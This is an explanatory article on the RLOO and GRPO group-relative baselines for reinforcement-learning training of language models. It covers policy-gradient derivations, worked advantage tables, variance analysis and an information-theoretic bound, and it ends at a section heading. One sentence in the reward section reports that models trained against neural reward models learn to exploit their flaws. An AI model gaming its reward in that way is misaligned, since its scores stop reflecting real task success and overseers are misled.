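# Group-relative baselines in GRPO and RLOO: learning from several answers to the same prompt

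## Learning from one score per answer, and the idea of comparing answers

Group-relative baselines are used to train language models by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes answers to questions, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. With a group-relative baseline, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the update depends on how each score compares with the others in the group. The two best-known algorithms that use such a baseline are RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) calls GRPO "a de facto standard" for training language models to reason.

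Comparing answers takes extra computation because the model must generate each additional answer in full. The same computation could instead be used to answer more questions once each. Which is better depends on how much each additional answer to the same question adds to the first.

### How a score becomes an update

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling software draws one at random using those probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt (the question or task given to the model) therefore usually differ. A rollout is one complete answer the model generates for a prompt during training, including any written reasoning.

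Each rollout then receives a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Mathematics and programming can use a simpler verifiable reward, which a program computes, often as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, a maths answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of hidden tests. A separate reward covered formatting. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that, over long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit their flaws.

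The model gets a single score for a long stretch of text. DeepSeek allowed rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, and the accuracy reward depended only on the final answer.

The policy gradient converts such numbers into a change of parameters. (The "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is the model under training.) Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces rollout y in response to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which for one prompt is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible answers. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of J is

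∇J = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x).

Nobody can carry out a sum over every possible answer. But the gradient of a logarithm gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, and this substitution turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself generates:

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ].

A handful of rollouts is enough for a rough estimate of an average. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the log-probability gradient, the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout y more likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the number in front of this gradient sets how far the update moves in that direction, and that a negative number reverses the move. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same number multiplies the gradient of every token, in good and bad steps alike. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

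A single reward of 1 doesn't show whether an answer was better than the model's usual answers to that prompt. Suppose the model answers two prompts once each and gets both right. Its success rate p, the probability that it earns reward 1 on a given prompt, is 0.95 on the first and 0.05 on the second. Plain REINFORCE gives both answers the same weight, 1. But almost any answer to the first prompt would have earned the reward, so there is little reason to prefer this one, whereas the model rarely finds a correct answer to the second. A reward of 0 multiplies the gradient by zero, so a wrong answer has no effect on the update, even on the first prompt, where wrong answers are rare.

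The estimate is still correct on average, because the pushes toward unremarkable successes cancel over enough rollouts. But it is noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is greater when rewards are sparse, with many samples at 0 or 1 instead of closely clustered values.

### Baselines, and what a critic costs

The standard remedy, which dates back to Williams's REINFORCE, is to subtract a number called a baseline from the reward before using it in the update. The difference is called the advantage, and it appears in the REINFORCE acronym as "offset reinforcement". If the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as the next section proves. A well-chosen baseline also makes individual estimates less noisy.

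The simplest choice is a running average of all rewards, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, consider a strong baseline for one with no parameters. It gives failures a negative weight, but it is the same number for every prompt. If the model has been answering half of its questions correctly, the running average is near 0.5, and a correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.5 on both the easy and the hard prompt. To distinguish these cases, the baseline has to depend on the prompt. The natural candidate is the expected reward on that prompt, which is p when rewards are 0 or 1. If p were known, a correct answer would get +0.05 on the easy prompt and +0.95 on the hard one, while a wrong answer would get −0.95 on the easy prompt and −0.05 on the hard one.

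The value of p is unknown during training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and which became the usual algorithm for learning from human feedback, estimates the expected reward with a critic, or value network. This second network takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy. The basic version does this by minimizing the squared difference between the critic's prediction and the reward the rollout eventually receives. PPO also clips the ratio between each token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that generated the rollout, to keep one batch of rollouts from moving the model too far. GRPO later kept this clipping.

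A critic for a language model is usually another large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it as typically comparable in size to the policy and a substantial burden on memory and computation. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO must hold in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy that limits how far the policy drifts, the reward model and the critic. Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers, and dropping the critic, leaves only the policy and the reference copy.

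The critic's prediction task is also hard. The reward arrives only at the last token, but the critic must predict it at every earlier one. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that reasoning models often reflect on what they have written and revise it. A partial answer that is heading for the wrong result may recover a thousand tokens later, so the text so far is a poor guide to the final reward. This argument is plausible, but it shows only that critics are difficult to train. A critic that works assigns a different value to each token and can in principle identify where an answer improved or went wrong. RLOO can't do this, and neither can GRPO in the usual case of one reward per answer, because both give every token in a rollout the same advantage.

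### Where the group baseline came from

Researchers used samples as baselines for one another years before the idea was applied to language models. In *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, Mnih and Rezende (2016) trained models with hidden discrete variables by drawing several guesses at the hidden values for each observation. The existing estimator multiplied the gradients of all the guesses by one shared number, so a guess that explained the observation well got no more weight than a poor one. Mnih and Rezende instead gave each guess its own baseline, computed from the other guesses in the set. This added no parameters and almost no computation, but it required more than one guess per observation. *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) later used the name "leave-one-out" for a baseline that averages the returns of the other samples. It also noted that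 this baseline rewards or punishes all the decisions in a sequence together, a weakness that GRPO and RLOO share.

RLOO descends from the version in a workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) argued that the common practice of sampling one prediction per input wastes data, and that several predictions for the same input also provide a baseline without extra sampling. They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits each of a set of locations and returns to the start. A neural network produced the tour one location at a time, much as a language model produces tokens, and was trained to reduce the tour's expected length.

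Kool and colleagues compared four estimators on problems with 20 locations. Two sampled a single tour per problem. One of these used the batch average as its baseline, and the other used the length of an additional tour that the network built greedily, by taking its most probable choice at each step. The other two estimators sampled several tours per problem and compared them with one another. One drew the tours independently, and the other never drew the same tour twice. The multi-sample estimators needed less data to reach the same performance, and excluding duplicates improved the results further.

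"Less data" here means fewer distinct problems, with the same number of tours per update. Kool, van Hoof and Welling's follow-up paper makes this explicit. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) drew four tours per problem and cut the batch from 512 problems to 128, so each update still used 512 tours. This also reduced the work of reading in problems, since the part of the network that encodes a problem had to run only once for four tours. Unlike the greedy tour, the baseline required no extra run of the model beyond the samples already in the batch.

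The saving on encoding is small for reasoning models. The maths prompts in *DeepSeek-R1* average 122 tokens, while answers can run to tens of thousands, so nearly all the work is in generating the answers. Excluding duplicates should also help less, because long answers almost never repeat word for word. Kool and colleagues found that independent draws with a leave-one-out baseline did about as well as their more elaborate estimator when the possible outputs were many and varied. They called the leave-one-out version "a simple yet strong estimator" and remarked that recent work had overlooked it.

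The idea reached language models in February 2024, in two papers. Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at Cohere and its research lab, applied the estimator from the 2019 workshop paper to learning from human feedback. They argued that, since the reward applies only to a finished answer, the algorithm can treat the whole answer as one action instead of modelling each token as a separate decision. They tested groups of two and four answers on summarization and dialogue, with scores from a learned reward model, and reported better results than with PPO.

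Ahmadian and colleagues explain that several samples help because each reward can serve as a baseline for the other answers, and because the update can average the gradient estimates from all the answers. Only the first benefit depends on the answers sharing a prompt. Averaging over more rollouts reduces noise whether they respond to one prompt or to many, so an experiment that raises the number of answers per prompt without reducing the number of prompts mixes the two effects. They also note that drawing more samples adds sampling time during training.

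The other paper, *DeepSeekMath* by Shao and colleagues, introduced GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the group's average reward. It also divides each answer's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. Shao and colleagues first used GRPO with a learned reward model. They argued, in part, that comparing answers to the same question suits the scores from such models, because the models are trained on comparisons of that kind. This argument does not apply to a program that marks each answer right or wrong on its own. They trained on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens for each. This raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems).

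GRPO might have remained one option among several if DeepSeek had not released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained one variant, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, using 32 questions with 16 answers each in every update. In the notation of the following sections, the number of prompts per update is B = 32, the group size is G = 16, and the sampling budget is N = B × G = 512 rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. This gain reflects the whole training setup, including the base model, the questions, the checkable rewards and the room for long answers, so it does not show how much the group comparison contributed.

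It was enough to make GRPO popular. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace its spread from R1, through a version of the R1 report that *Nature* published in 2025, to other open models such as Qwen2.5 and to agents that use external tools. They also point out that the work that introduced the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" used PPO with a critic. Verifiable rewards and group baselines are therefore separate ideas, even though most people first encountered them together.

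### Two formulas and one group of eight

Let r₁, …, r_G be the rewards of the G rollouts for one prompt. RLOO uses the leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other G−1 rollouts:

RLOO advantage of rollout i = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1).

GRPO uses the group-mean baseline, which includes the rollout's own reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

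GRPO advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards).

Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and gets two answers right. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so the leave-one-out baseline is 1/7 and the advantage is 1 − 1/7, or +0.857. For an incorrect answer, two of the other seven are correct, so the advantage is 0 − 2/7, or −0.286. GRPO uses the same baseline for every answer, 2/8 = 0.25, and divides the difference by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and an incorrect one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

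| Number that multiplies the log-probability gradient | Each of the 2 correct rollouts | Each of the 6 incorrect rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO advantage | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |

These GRPO values use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. Software that divides by G−1 gives +1.62 and −0.54 instead.

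In each of the last three rows, the eight numbers add up to zero, apart from rounding. The six failures now have as much total weight in the update as the two successes, whereas with the bare reward they would have had none. The three rows differ only in scale. Lambert shows that the RLOO advantage always equals the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by G/(G−1), which is 8/7 here. That factor is the same for every prompt as long as G is. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation, which changes from one group to the next, so prompts of different difficulty end up with different weights.

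Now suppose the same model gets seven of eight answers right on an easier prompt. Under RLOO, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 6/7 = +0.143, a sixth of what a correct answer had before, and the wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. The reward for a correct answer is still 1, but RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven rollouts, which estimates how easy the prompt is. The estimate is rough because it uses only seven outcomes, each 0 or 1. A group whose rollouts all get the same reward is called a zero-variance group. Every advantage in it is zero, so its rewards contribute nothing to the update.

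## What the algebra proves about subtracting the group's average

Subtracting the group's average changes every weight in the update. When all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct, plain REINFORCE makes each of them more likely, while RLOO doesn't change the model. On average, though, RLOO's update is the same as plain REINFORCE's, and the group-mean baseline shortens the average update without changing its direction. The subtraction also changes the noise, meaning how far a single estimate tends to land from its average. The noise can go down or up, depending on the prompt.

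### Why the average update stays the same

For one prompt, RLOO estimates the policy gradient by averaging (rᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ over the group, where sᵢ is the log-probability gradient of rollout i and bᵢ is its leave-one-out baseline. Without the baseline, the average of rᵢsᵢ has the true gradient ∇J as its expected value. The RLOO estimate is therefore also unbiased if the subtracted part, bᵢsᵢ, is zero on average.

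The log-probability gradient itself has mean zero. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient:

E[s] = Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0.

Making some answers more likely has to make others less likely, and these pushes cancel when the model's own probabilities weight them.

The baseline is also independent of the rollout it applies to. It uses only the rewards of the other rollouts, and the model generates each rollout separately, so rollout i carries no information about bᵢ. For independent quantities, the mean of a product is the product of the means:

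E[bᵢsᵢ] = E[bᵢ] · E[sᵢ] = 0.

So E[(rᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ] = E[rᵢsᵢ] = ∇J for every rollout, and the average of (rᵢ − bᵢ)sᵢ over the group also has expected value ∇J. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives the same proof, and *ARMS* (2021), a paper on gradients for binary variables, credits it to Kool, van Hoof and Welling.

The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the mean of the other rewards as a "parameter-free value-function", an unbiased estimate of the expected reward, but the proof would also allow the reward from a single other rollout, or even a random number. A bad baseline adds noise to the gradient estimate without changing its average direction. The proof does require independent rollouts from the model whose gradient is being estimated. It therefore does not cover the scheme Kool and colleagues used to avoid drawing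 the same tour twice, which makes each draw depend on the others.

The cancellation can be checked by hand in a small model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses one with a single parameter θ and two possible answers. The model is right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and its log-probability gradient is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. If p is 0.9, these are +0.1 and −0.9, and their mean is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.09. With groups of two, RLOO's estimate is 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong. If they differ, which happens 18% of the time, the advantages are +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, and the estimate is ½ × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The average over all groups is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, which equals the true gradient, although no single group gives that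 value.

### Leaving the answer's own reward in the average

The group-mean baseline breaks the independence condition because it contains the reward of the rollout being scored. This does little harm, because the resulting advantages differ from RLOO's only by the constant factor already mentioned. Bay and Yearick prove this in one line. The sum of all G rewards is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the group mean is that sum divided by G, and

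rᵢ − group mean = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ).

The expected value of the estimate is therefore (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. This factor is 1/2 for groups of two, 7/8 for groups of eight and 63/64 for groups of 64. In the two-answer model, groups of two with different answers would give 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the average would be 0.045.

The shrinkage arises because the baseline includes 1/G of the rollout's own reward, so subtracting the baseline cancels 1/G of the signal. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the group-mean version biased. But the bias only shortens the average update without changing its direction, and multiplying the learning rate by G/(G − 1) removes it if every prompt has the same number of rollouts.

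Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain the factor by treating the policy gradient as a covariance. The log-probability gradient s has mean zero, so the policy gradient for a prompt equals the covariance between the reward and s. The standard way to estimate this covariance from G answers is to subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, multiply by that answer's s, add up the products and divide by G − 1, because dividing by G gives an answer that is too small on average. RLOO computes exactly this sample covariance, while the group-mean version divides by G.

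The covariance form also shows that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the update once the group average is subtracted. A grader that gives 10 for a right answer and 9 for a wrong one trains the model the same way as one that gives 1 and 0. Plain REINFORCE has the same average update under either grader, but its updates would be far noisier under the first.

### The estimate as an average over pairs

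RLOO's estimate looks like a sum over individual rollouts, each with its own advantage. Zhou and colleagues rewrote it as an average over pairs, which makes the comparison explicit. The difference rᵢ − bᵢ is the average of rᵢ − rⱼ over the other G − 1 rollouts j. Substituting this into the estimate gives

estimate = (1 / (G(G − 1))) · Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ) sᵢ,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rollouts. The names i and j are interchangeable, so the sum of (rⱼ − ri) sⱼ over the same pairs has the same value. Averaging the two versions gives

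estimate = average over all pairs of ½ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Statisticians call an average of this kind, over all pairs in a sample, a U-statistic of order two. The sample variance is another example, since it equals half the squared difference, averaged over all pairs.

Two rollouts with equal rewards contribute nothing as a pair. If their rewards differ, the pair moves the model toward the better rollout and away from the worse one, in proportion to the difference. With 0/1 rewards and k correct rollouts out of G, only the k(G − k) pairs with one correct and one incorrect rollout contribute. In the earlier group of eight with two correct rollouts, that is 12 of the 28 pairs. One correct rollout would give 7 such pairs, and four would give 16, the most possible for a group of eight.

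These mixed pairs sum to an update that Bay and Yearick write as the mean log-probability gradient of the correct rollouts minus that of the incorrect ones, times a number that depends only on k and G. For RLOO the number is k(G − k)/(G(G − 1)), or 0.214 for two correct answers out of eight. Its average over random groups is p(1 − p) whatever the group size, so a larger group does not make the update larger on average, though it does make it steadier.

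The 28 pairs all come from the same eight rollouts, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) measured how much the rollouts' contributions overlap when training a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In selected layers, the effective rank of the contributions, a rough count of the distinct directions they cover, stayed near 2 for groups of two, four and eight. The effective rank for a group of two cannot exceed 2, so only the results for the larger groups are informative. They suggest that additional rollouts mostly refine directions already present.

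The pairwise form slightly narrows which tokens the update affects. If two rollouts begin with identical text, the gradients of the shared tokens cancel in sᵢ − sⱼ. After that shared text, the update still treats good and bad steps alike.

### How close the group comes to knowing p

The group supplies an estimate of p, and the estimation error adds noise. Zhou and colleagues measured this cost against an "oracle", an algorithm that subtracts the prompt's true expected reward, which is p for 0/1 rewards. The oracle knows how often the model succeeds, but not which answers are right. RLOO's estimate splits into two parts:

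estimate = average of (rᵢ − p)sᵢ − average of (bᵢ − p)sᵢ.

The average of (rᵢ − p)sᵢ is what the oracle would compute. The average of (bᵢ − p)sᵢ comes entirely from errors in the baseline. It has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the oracle's part, so the gradient error is simply the sum of the two. For a fixed prompt, the oracle's error falls in proportion to 1/G. Gong and colleagues give an exact formula for the extra error:

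(Var(r) · E‖s‖² + ‖∇J‖²) / (G(G − 1)),

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward and ‖s‖² is the squared length of the log-probability gradient. The extra error falls roughly as 1/G², so its share of the total shrinks as the group grows. This is the oracle result of Zhou and colleagues: for large G, the group baseline has nearly the same gradient error as a baseline that knows p exactly. They consider the extra error negligible at the 64 rollouts per question used in *DeepSeekMath*.

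The result requires bounded rewards and independent rollouts from the current model. It applies to a simplified GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reuse rollouts for several updates or penalize drift from a reference model. It also compares the two baselines with the same number of prompts and the same group size. The error from the choice of prompts in a batch is the same for both, and comparing answers to the same prompt can't reduce it. The oracle result therefore doesn't show that large groups are the best use of a fixed budget.

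### The gain at each success rate

A baseline that nearly matches the oracle may be only slightly better than no baseline, depending on the success rate. The calculation below, for 0/1 rewards, is not from a published source, but it agrees with the general variance formulas of Han and Hu. It assumes that the squared length of the log-probability gradient is uncorrelated with the reward, so right and wrong answers have the same mean squared gradient length, L.

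The second moment of one rollout's contribution, the expected value of ‖(r − b)s‖², measures the noise. Without a baseline, a correct rollout contributes s and an incorrect one contributes nothing, so the second moment is pL. With the leave-one-out baseline, r and b are independent and have the same mean, so the expected value of (r − b)² is the sum of their variances. The reward's variance is p(1 − p), and the baseline averages G − 1 such rewards, so its variance is p(1 − p)/(G − 1). These add up to p(1 − p)G/(G − 1), which makes the second moment p(1 − p)LG/(G − 1).

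The factor G/(G − 1) comes from estimating p from the group. If the true gradient is short compared with the gradients of individual rollouts, G rollouts with a leave-one-out baseline are about as noisy as G − 1 rollouts with a known p. Having to estimate p therefore doubles the noise in a group of two, but adds only 14% in a group of eight and 1.6% in a group of 64.

Subtracting the baseline multiplies the second moment by (1 − p)G/(G − 1), so it reduces the second moment only if p is greater than 1/G. With G = 8, the baseline cuts the second moment from 0.9L to 0.103L at p = 0.9, but raises it from 0.1L to 0.103L at p = 0.1. The exact threshold for the noise of the whole group's estimate is a little above 1/G, because of a small term that involves the length of the true gradient.

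With 0/1 rewards, subtracting nothing is nearly right on hard prompts, because the model almost always fails and the expected reward p is close to 0. The group's estimate of p then mainly adds its own error. On easy prompts p is close to 1, so subtracting the group's estimate is a large improvement over subtracting nothing.

This is consistent with the proof by Zhou and colleagues that the group baseline has a strictly smaller error than no baseline, because they compare the errors after dropping the terms that vanish fastest as G grows. When p is below 1/G, those terms determine which error is smaller.

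Many implementations could equally well score a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1. Every squared reward is then 1, so the second moment without a baseline is L at every success rate. With the leave-one-out baseline, the second moment is 4p(1 − p)G/(G − 1) times L. At G = 8 and p = 0.1, the baseline therefore cuts it from L to 0.411L, although it did not reduce the second moment for the same prompt and answers under 0/1 rewards.

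Changing the scores from 0/1 to ±1 doesn't improve the group-relative update. It doubles the distance between a right and a wrong answer, which doubles all the gradients and multiplies every second moment by 4. After division by 4, the leave-one-out second moment is the same under both scorings, and only the second moment without a baseline differs. Scoring answers ±1 is in effect the same as scoring them 0/1 and subtracting a fixed baseline of ½. The table shows the second moments for groups of eight on this common scale, in units of L.

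| Success rate p | 0/1 rewards, no baseline | ±1 rewards, no baseline | Leave-one-out baseline, either coding | Baseline equal to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

With ±1 rewards, the group baseline reduces noise on hard and easy prompts but slightly increases it on prompts with intermediate success rates, between about 0.32 and 0.68 for groups of eight. A claim that group baselines reduce noise by some factor therefore means little without the reward coding and the mix of prompts.

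### When right and wrong answers have gradients of different lengths

Zhou and colleagues also need the assumption about gradient lengths to show that, for large G, no baseline that depends only on the prompt beats the group's. Han and Hu doubt that the assumption holds for language models, because the squared length of the log-probability gradient grows with the length of the answer, and answer length tends to correlate with reward.

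In general, the baseline with the least noise is an average of the rewards, weighted by each answer's squared gradient length. It equals p only if right and wrong answers have the same average squared gradient length. Suppose that half the answers are right and that the wrong ones have twice the squared gradient length. The best baseline is then ⅓, but using ½ raises the second moment by only 12.5%. This is consistent with the results of a 2022 paper. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) found that the expected reward usually does about as well as the best baseline, but showed that it can do arbitrarily worse.

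Subtracting the expected reward can increase the variance, as the two-answer model shows. When the success rate p is 0.9, the rare wrong answer has a gradient nine times as long as the right one's. Without a baseline, the variance of a single rollout's contribution is 0.0009. Subtracting the true expected reward of 0.9 raises it to 0.0576, which is 64 times as much, because the wrong answer's long gradient now gets a weight of −0.9. A baseline of 0.1 would remove the noise, since either answer would then contribute exactly 0.09. A language model spreads its probability over many different right answers, so the difference in length between its right and wrong answers' gradients should be much smaller. Still, the calculation by success rate is only a guide to the size of the effect.

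### Why less noise need not mean better training

All of these results describe one update at one setting of the parameters. Zhou and colleagues connect them to the end of training by proving an upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. A smaller gradient error gives a smaller bound, but they point out that a smaller bound does not imply a smaller shortfall. The bound also assumes that the gradient is never small while much improvement remains. Even the two-answer model fails this condition unless θ stays within a bounded range, because the gradient p(1 − p) vanishes as p approaches 0, although nearly all of the possible reward is still to be gained.

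A baseline can also affect training through more than its effect on variance. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that picked the best action less than 1% of the time. They used natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. They compared the baseline that minimizes variance with one ½ higher and one ½ lower, which give the same variance as each other. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but some runs with each of the other two settled on the action worth 0.7.

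The sign of the advantage explains the difference. With a low baseline, almost any action the policy tries gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, so the policy can settle on a mediocre action by repeating it. A mediocre action gets a negative advantage if the baseline is high, which makes the policy more likely to try others. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) later proved that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 when the baseline is the expected reward, but can fail without a baseline. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. The paper concludes that the baseline works by making the updates less aggressive.

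These theorems concern natural policy gradient on small problems, with one sampled action per update, and GRPO and RLOO do not use that method. But Chung and colleagues saw similar locking-in with the ordinary policy gradient, and the mechanism is relevant to 0/1 rewards, where plain REINFORCE never gives a wrong answer a negative weight and so only reinforces right answers the model has already found. A group baseline makes wrong answers less likely whenever the group also contains a right one. It may therefore change how a model learns from hard prompts even where, by the calculation above, it does not reduce the noise.

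## Counting bits: what a group of rewards can tell the learner

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the amount that a fair coin toss reveals. By this measure, comparing answers to the same prompt adds no information to their rewards, and a larger group yields fewer bits about the correct answer per reward. The comparison is useful because it separates how easy the prompt was from how good the answer was, which a single reward mixes together. For example, a reward of 1 alone doesn't show whether the prompt was easy, but seven wrong answers to the same prompt suggest that it was hard.

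### At most one bit per reward

The less predictable an observation is, the more information it carries. An event of probability q gives log₂(1/q) bits, so a one-in-eight event gives 3 bits and a certain event gives none. For a 0/1 reward on a prompt with success rate p, the average over the two outcomes is the entropy

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The entropy peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A reward carries 1 bit at a success rate of 4/8, 0.81 bits at 2/8 and 0.54 bits at 1/8. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this peak as one of four reasons to train on prompts that the model gets right about half the time.

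At p = 0.01, a pass/fail reward carries only 0.08 bits. Showing the model the correct answer to such a prompt would give log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so when the model rarely succeeds, a reward provides much less information than a correct answer would. A model that goes from one success in 100,000 to near-certain success improves tenfold five times, and during the first four of these improvements each reward carries less than half a bit.

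*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters learned from rewards as well as full fine-tuning in mathematics experiments, and it uses the one-bit ceiling to explain why. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter that modifies their effect, whereas full fine-tuning changes every weight. The adapter's rank sets its size, and rank 1 is the smallest. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. The same count gives 5.3 million bits for the whole training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

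Each of these bits requires a complete answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares them with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The essay estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits per token for most of the run. It estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens when answers are longer than 10,000 tokens, and may provide less than 1 bit per million tokens on long agent tasks. The essay adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model learns, and that much of the information in web text is of little use.

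### Eight answers to one question

Both counts add up the rewards as if each concerned a separate question. Suppose a problem has one correct final answer, and a program gives reward 1 to every rollout that ends with it and 0 to the rest. The model writes eight rollouts, which end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 20 and 7. Eight rewards of 0 or 1 can form 256 patterns, but only five are possible here, because the correct answer is 12, 15, 20, 7 or something else, and each case determines all eight rewards. Together, the rewards therefore carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits.

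In general, a group with M distinct final answers allows M + 1 reward patterns, one for each answer being correct and one for none. The group therefore reveals at most log₂(M + 1) bits about the correct answer. Since M cannot exceed the group size G, the ceiling grows only with the logarithm of G:

| Group size G | Most bits about the answer, log₂(G + 1) | Most bits per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
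| 2 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 4.09 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 6.02 | 0.09 |

The rewards give overlapping information because they all depend on the same unknown, the correct answer. Once the program marks a rollout ending in 12 as correct, anyone who can read the other rollouts' final answers can predict their rewards.

*PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same count for a learner that guesses labels and is told only whether each guess is right. After c guesses about one item and a final prediction, the learner can be right for at most c + 1 of the possible labels, one for each guess and one more if every guess failed. This learner guesses one at a time, so it can avoid repeating a wrong guess. GRPO and RLOO draw the whole group before any grading, so several rollouts often give the same wrong answer.

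The actual information can be far below the ceiling. *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* (2026) calculates that a single yes-or-no probe reveals H(1/n) bits about one marked item among n equally likely ones. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If all were equally likely, one guess would carry 0.011 bits and eight different guesses 0.09 bits, compared with a ceiling of 3.17. These numbers are small because wrong guesses eliminate so little. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses this limit in a proof about searching with a checker: q failed checks rule out at most q candidates. A group of eight wrong answers therefore leaves at least 992 of the 1,000 possible answers.

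Right-or-wrong feedback can also require many more training examples. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) gives two families of problems, one with two possible labels per item and one with k, that are equally complex by a standard measure. With right-or-wrong feedback, the numbers of examples they need differ by a factor of at least order k.

For single-answer problems, the group bound lowers the earlier totals. The 10,000 problems with 32 answers each could reveal at most 10,000 × log₂ 33, or about 50,000 bits about the correct answers, instead of 320,000. If every question in R1-Zero's training had a single final answer, the total would fall from 5.3 million bits to 1.4 million. Each update, with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, could reveal at most 131 bits, while the same 512 rollouts spread over 512 questions could reveal up to 512 bits. For learning as much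 as possible about the correct answers, asking more questions is therefore better by this measure than sampling larger groups.

### What the bound assumes

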